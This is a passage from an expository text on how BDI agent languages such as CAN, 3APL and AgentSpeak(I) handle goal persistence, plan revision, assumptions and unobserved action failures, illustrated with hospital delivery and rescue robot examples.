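Most BDI agents recover in simpler ways, by retrying a goal or changing the procedure. A proof about recovery can make two rather different claims. Winikoff describes work that deliberately puts faults into a model and then checks formulas such as

`fault → optional ◇recovered`

`fault → inevitable ◇recovered`

A hospital would want the second, since the first is true if the system recovers on just one branch.

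The agent language CAN, which the drone and the submarine used, has a construct for persistent goals that combines a success condition, a set of procedures and a failure condition. As with single-minded commitment, the agent stops only when it believes that one of the two conditions is true. If a procedure finishes without producing the desired belief, the agent starts again.

The original rules of the agent language CAN can make an agent too stubborn. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) describes a thirsty agent that goes to buy a can of soda at a shop that has sold out. Under the original rules, the agent might wait indefinitely for a delivery, even though the shop has bottled water. The paper's revised language lets the agent drop the subgoal of buying soda when it has another way to quench its thirst.

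They acknowledge that retrying assumes there is good reason to believe a procedure will achieve its goal whenever its applicability condition is true. Otherwise the agent may keep choosing procedures that never work. This assumption is much the same as what the verification rule is used to prove, so retrying can't replace that proof.

The language also specifies when sensor reports arrive. In each cycle, the agent takes a step and records its expected effects, takes in any sensor reports, and then updates its goals. Suppose the robot releases the parcel in the corridor and records that the parcel is in the ward. If a sensor immediately reports otherwise, the report removes the false belief before the robot can drop its goal. The robot can then try again, but it needs a procedure that starts with picking up the parcel. Without such a report, it drops the goal, as the committed robot with the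 faulty arrival sensor did.

### Changing the plan

An agent can also revise a plan that it is already carrying out. In the language 3APL, plan revision rules can replace a plan when the agent reaches an action that it can't execute. For the hospital robot, a rule might replace

`drive through; release`

with

`ring the bell; wait; drive through; release`

*Reasoning about plan revision in BDI agent programs* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2011) provides a logic for such programs, with a complete set of axioms. The logic covers both normal runs and "exceptional" ones, in which the agent has to revise its plan. This is useful because SimpleAPL's safety proofs had left out runs in which a plan stalls.

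The robot has to recognise that it can't execute the action before it can revise its plan. If it decides this by testing the action's precondition against its beliefs, as in SimpleAPL, it revises the plan only when it doesn't believe that the door is open. If it wrongly believes that the door is open, it won't ring the bell.

*Agent Programming Language with Incomplete Knowledge* (Vo and Ghose, 2004) puts the assumptions into the procedure. In AgentSpeak(I), the language it presents, some conditions have to follow from the agent's beliefs, while others only have to be consistent with them, so the agent can act on an assumption it hasn't confirmed. The agent can also have invariant conditions, which it rechecks whenever it chooses a procedure for a subgoal.

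Their example is a robot that rescues people from a disaster site. It assumes that a path is clear unless it believes otherwise. Its rescue procedure also assumes, as an invariant, that either the person is still trapped at the expected place or the robot is already carrying them. If the robot learns on the way that somebody else has rescued the person, this assumption contradicts its beliefs. The robot then discards the rescue procedure, together with the procedures for its subgoals, and considers the original goal again.

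This seems a better way to handle missing information than the closed-world assumption, because the robot can proceed without treating its guess as a fact. But the robot learns about a problem only when it can observe it. The rescue robot can sense only the paths next to it, so it may walk most of the way to a blocked path before it changes its plan.

Adding more procedures doesn't help if an agent can't observe a failure. Suppose that Winikoff and Cranefield's agent, whose actions fail 5% of the time, misses one failure in ten. A successful run involves at least 25 actions, each with a 0.5% chance of failing unnoticed. The agent still reports failure less than 1% of the time, but in about 12% of the runs it counts as successful, at least one action has failed unnoticed, so the agent didn't try an alternative.
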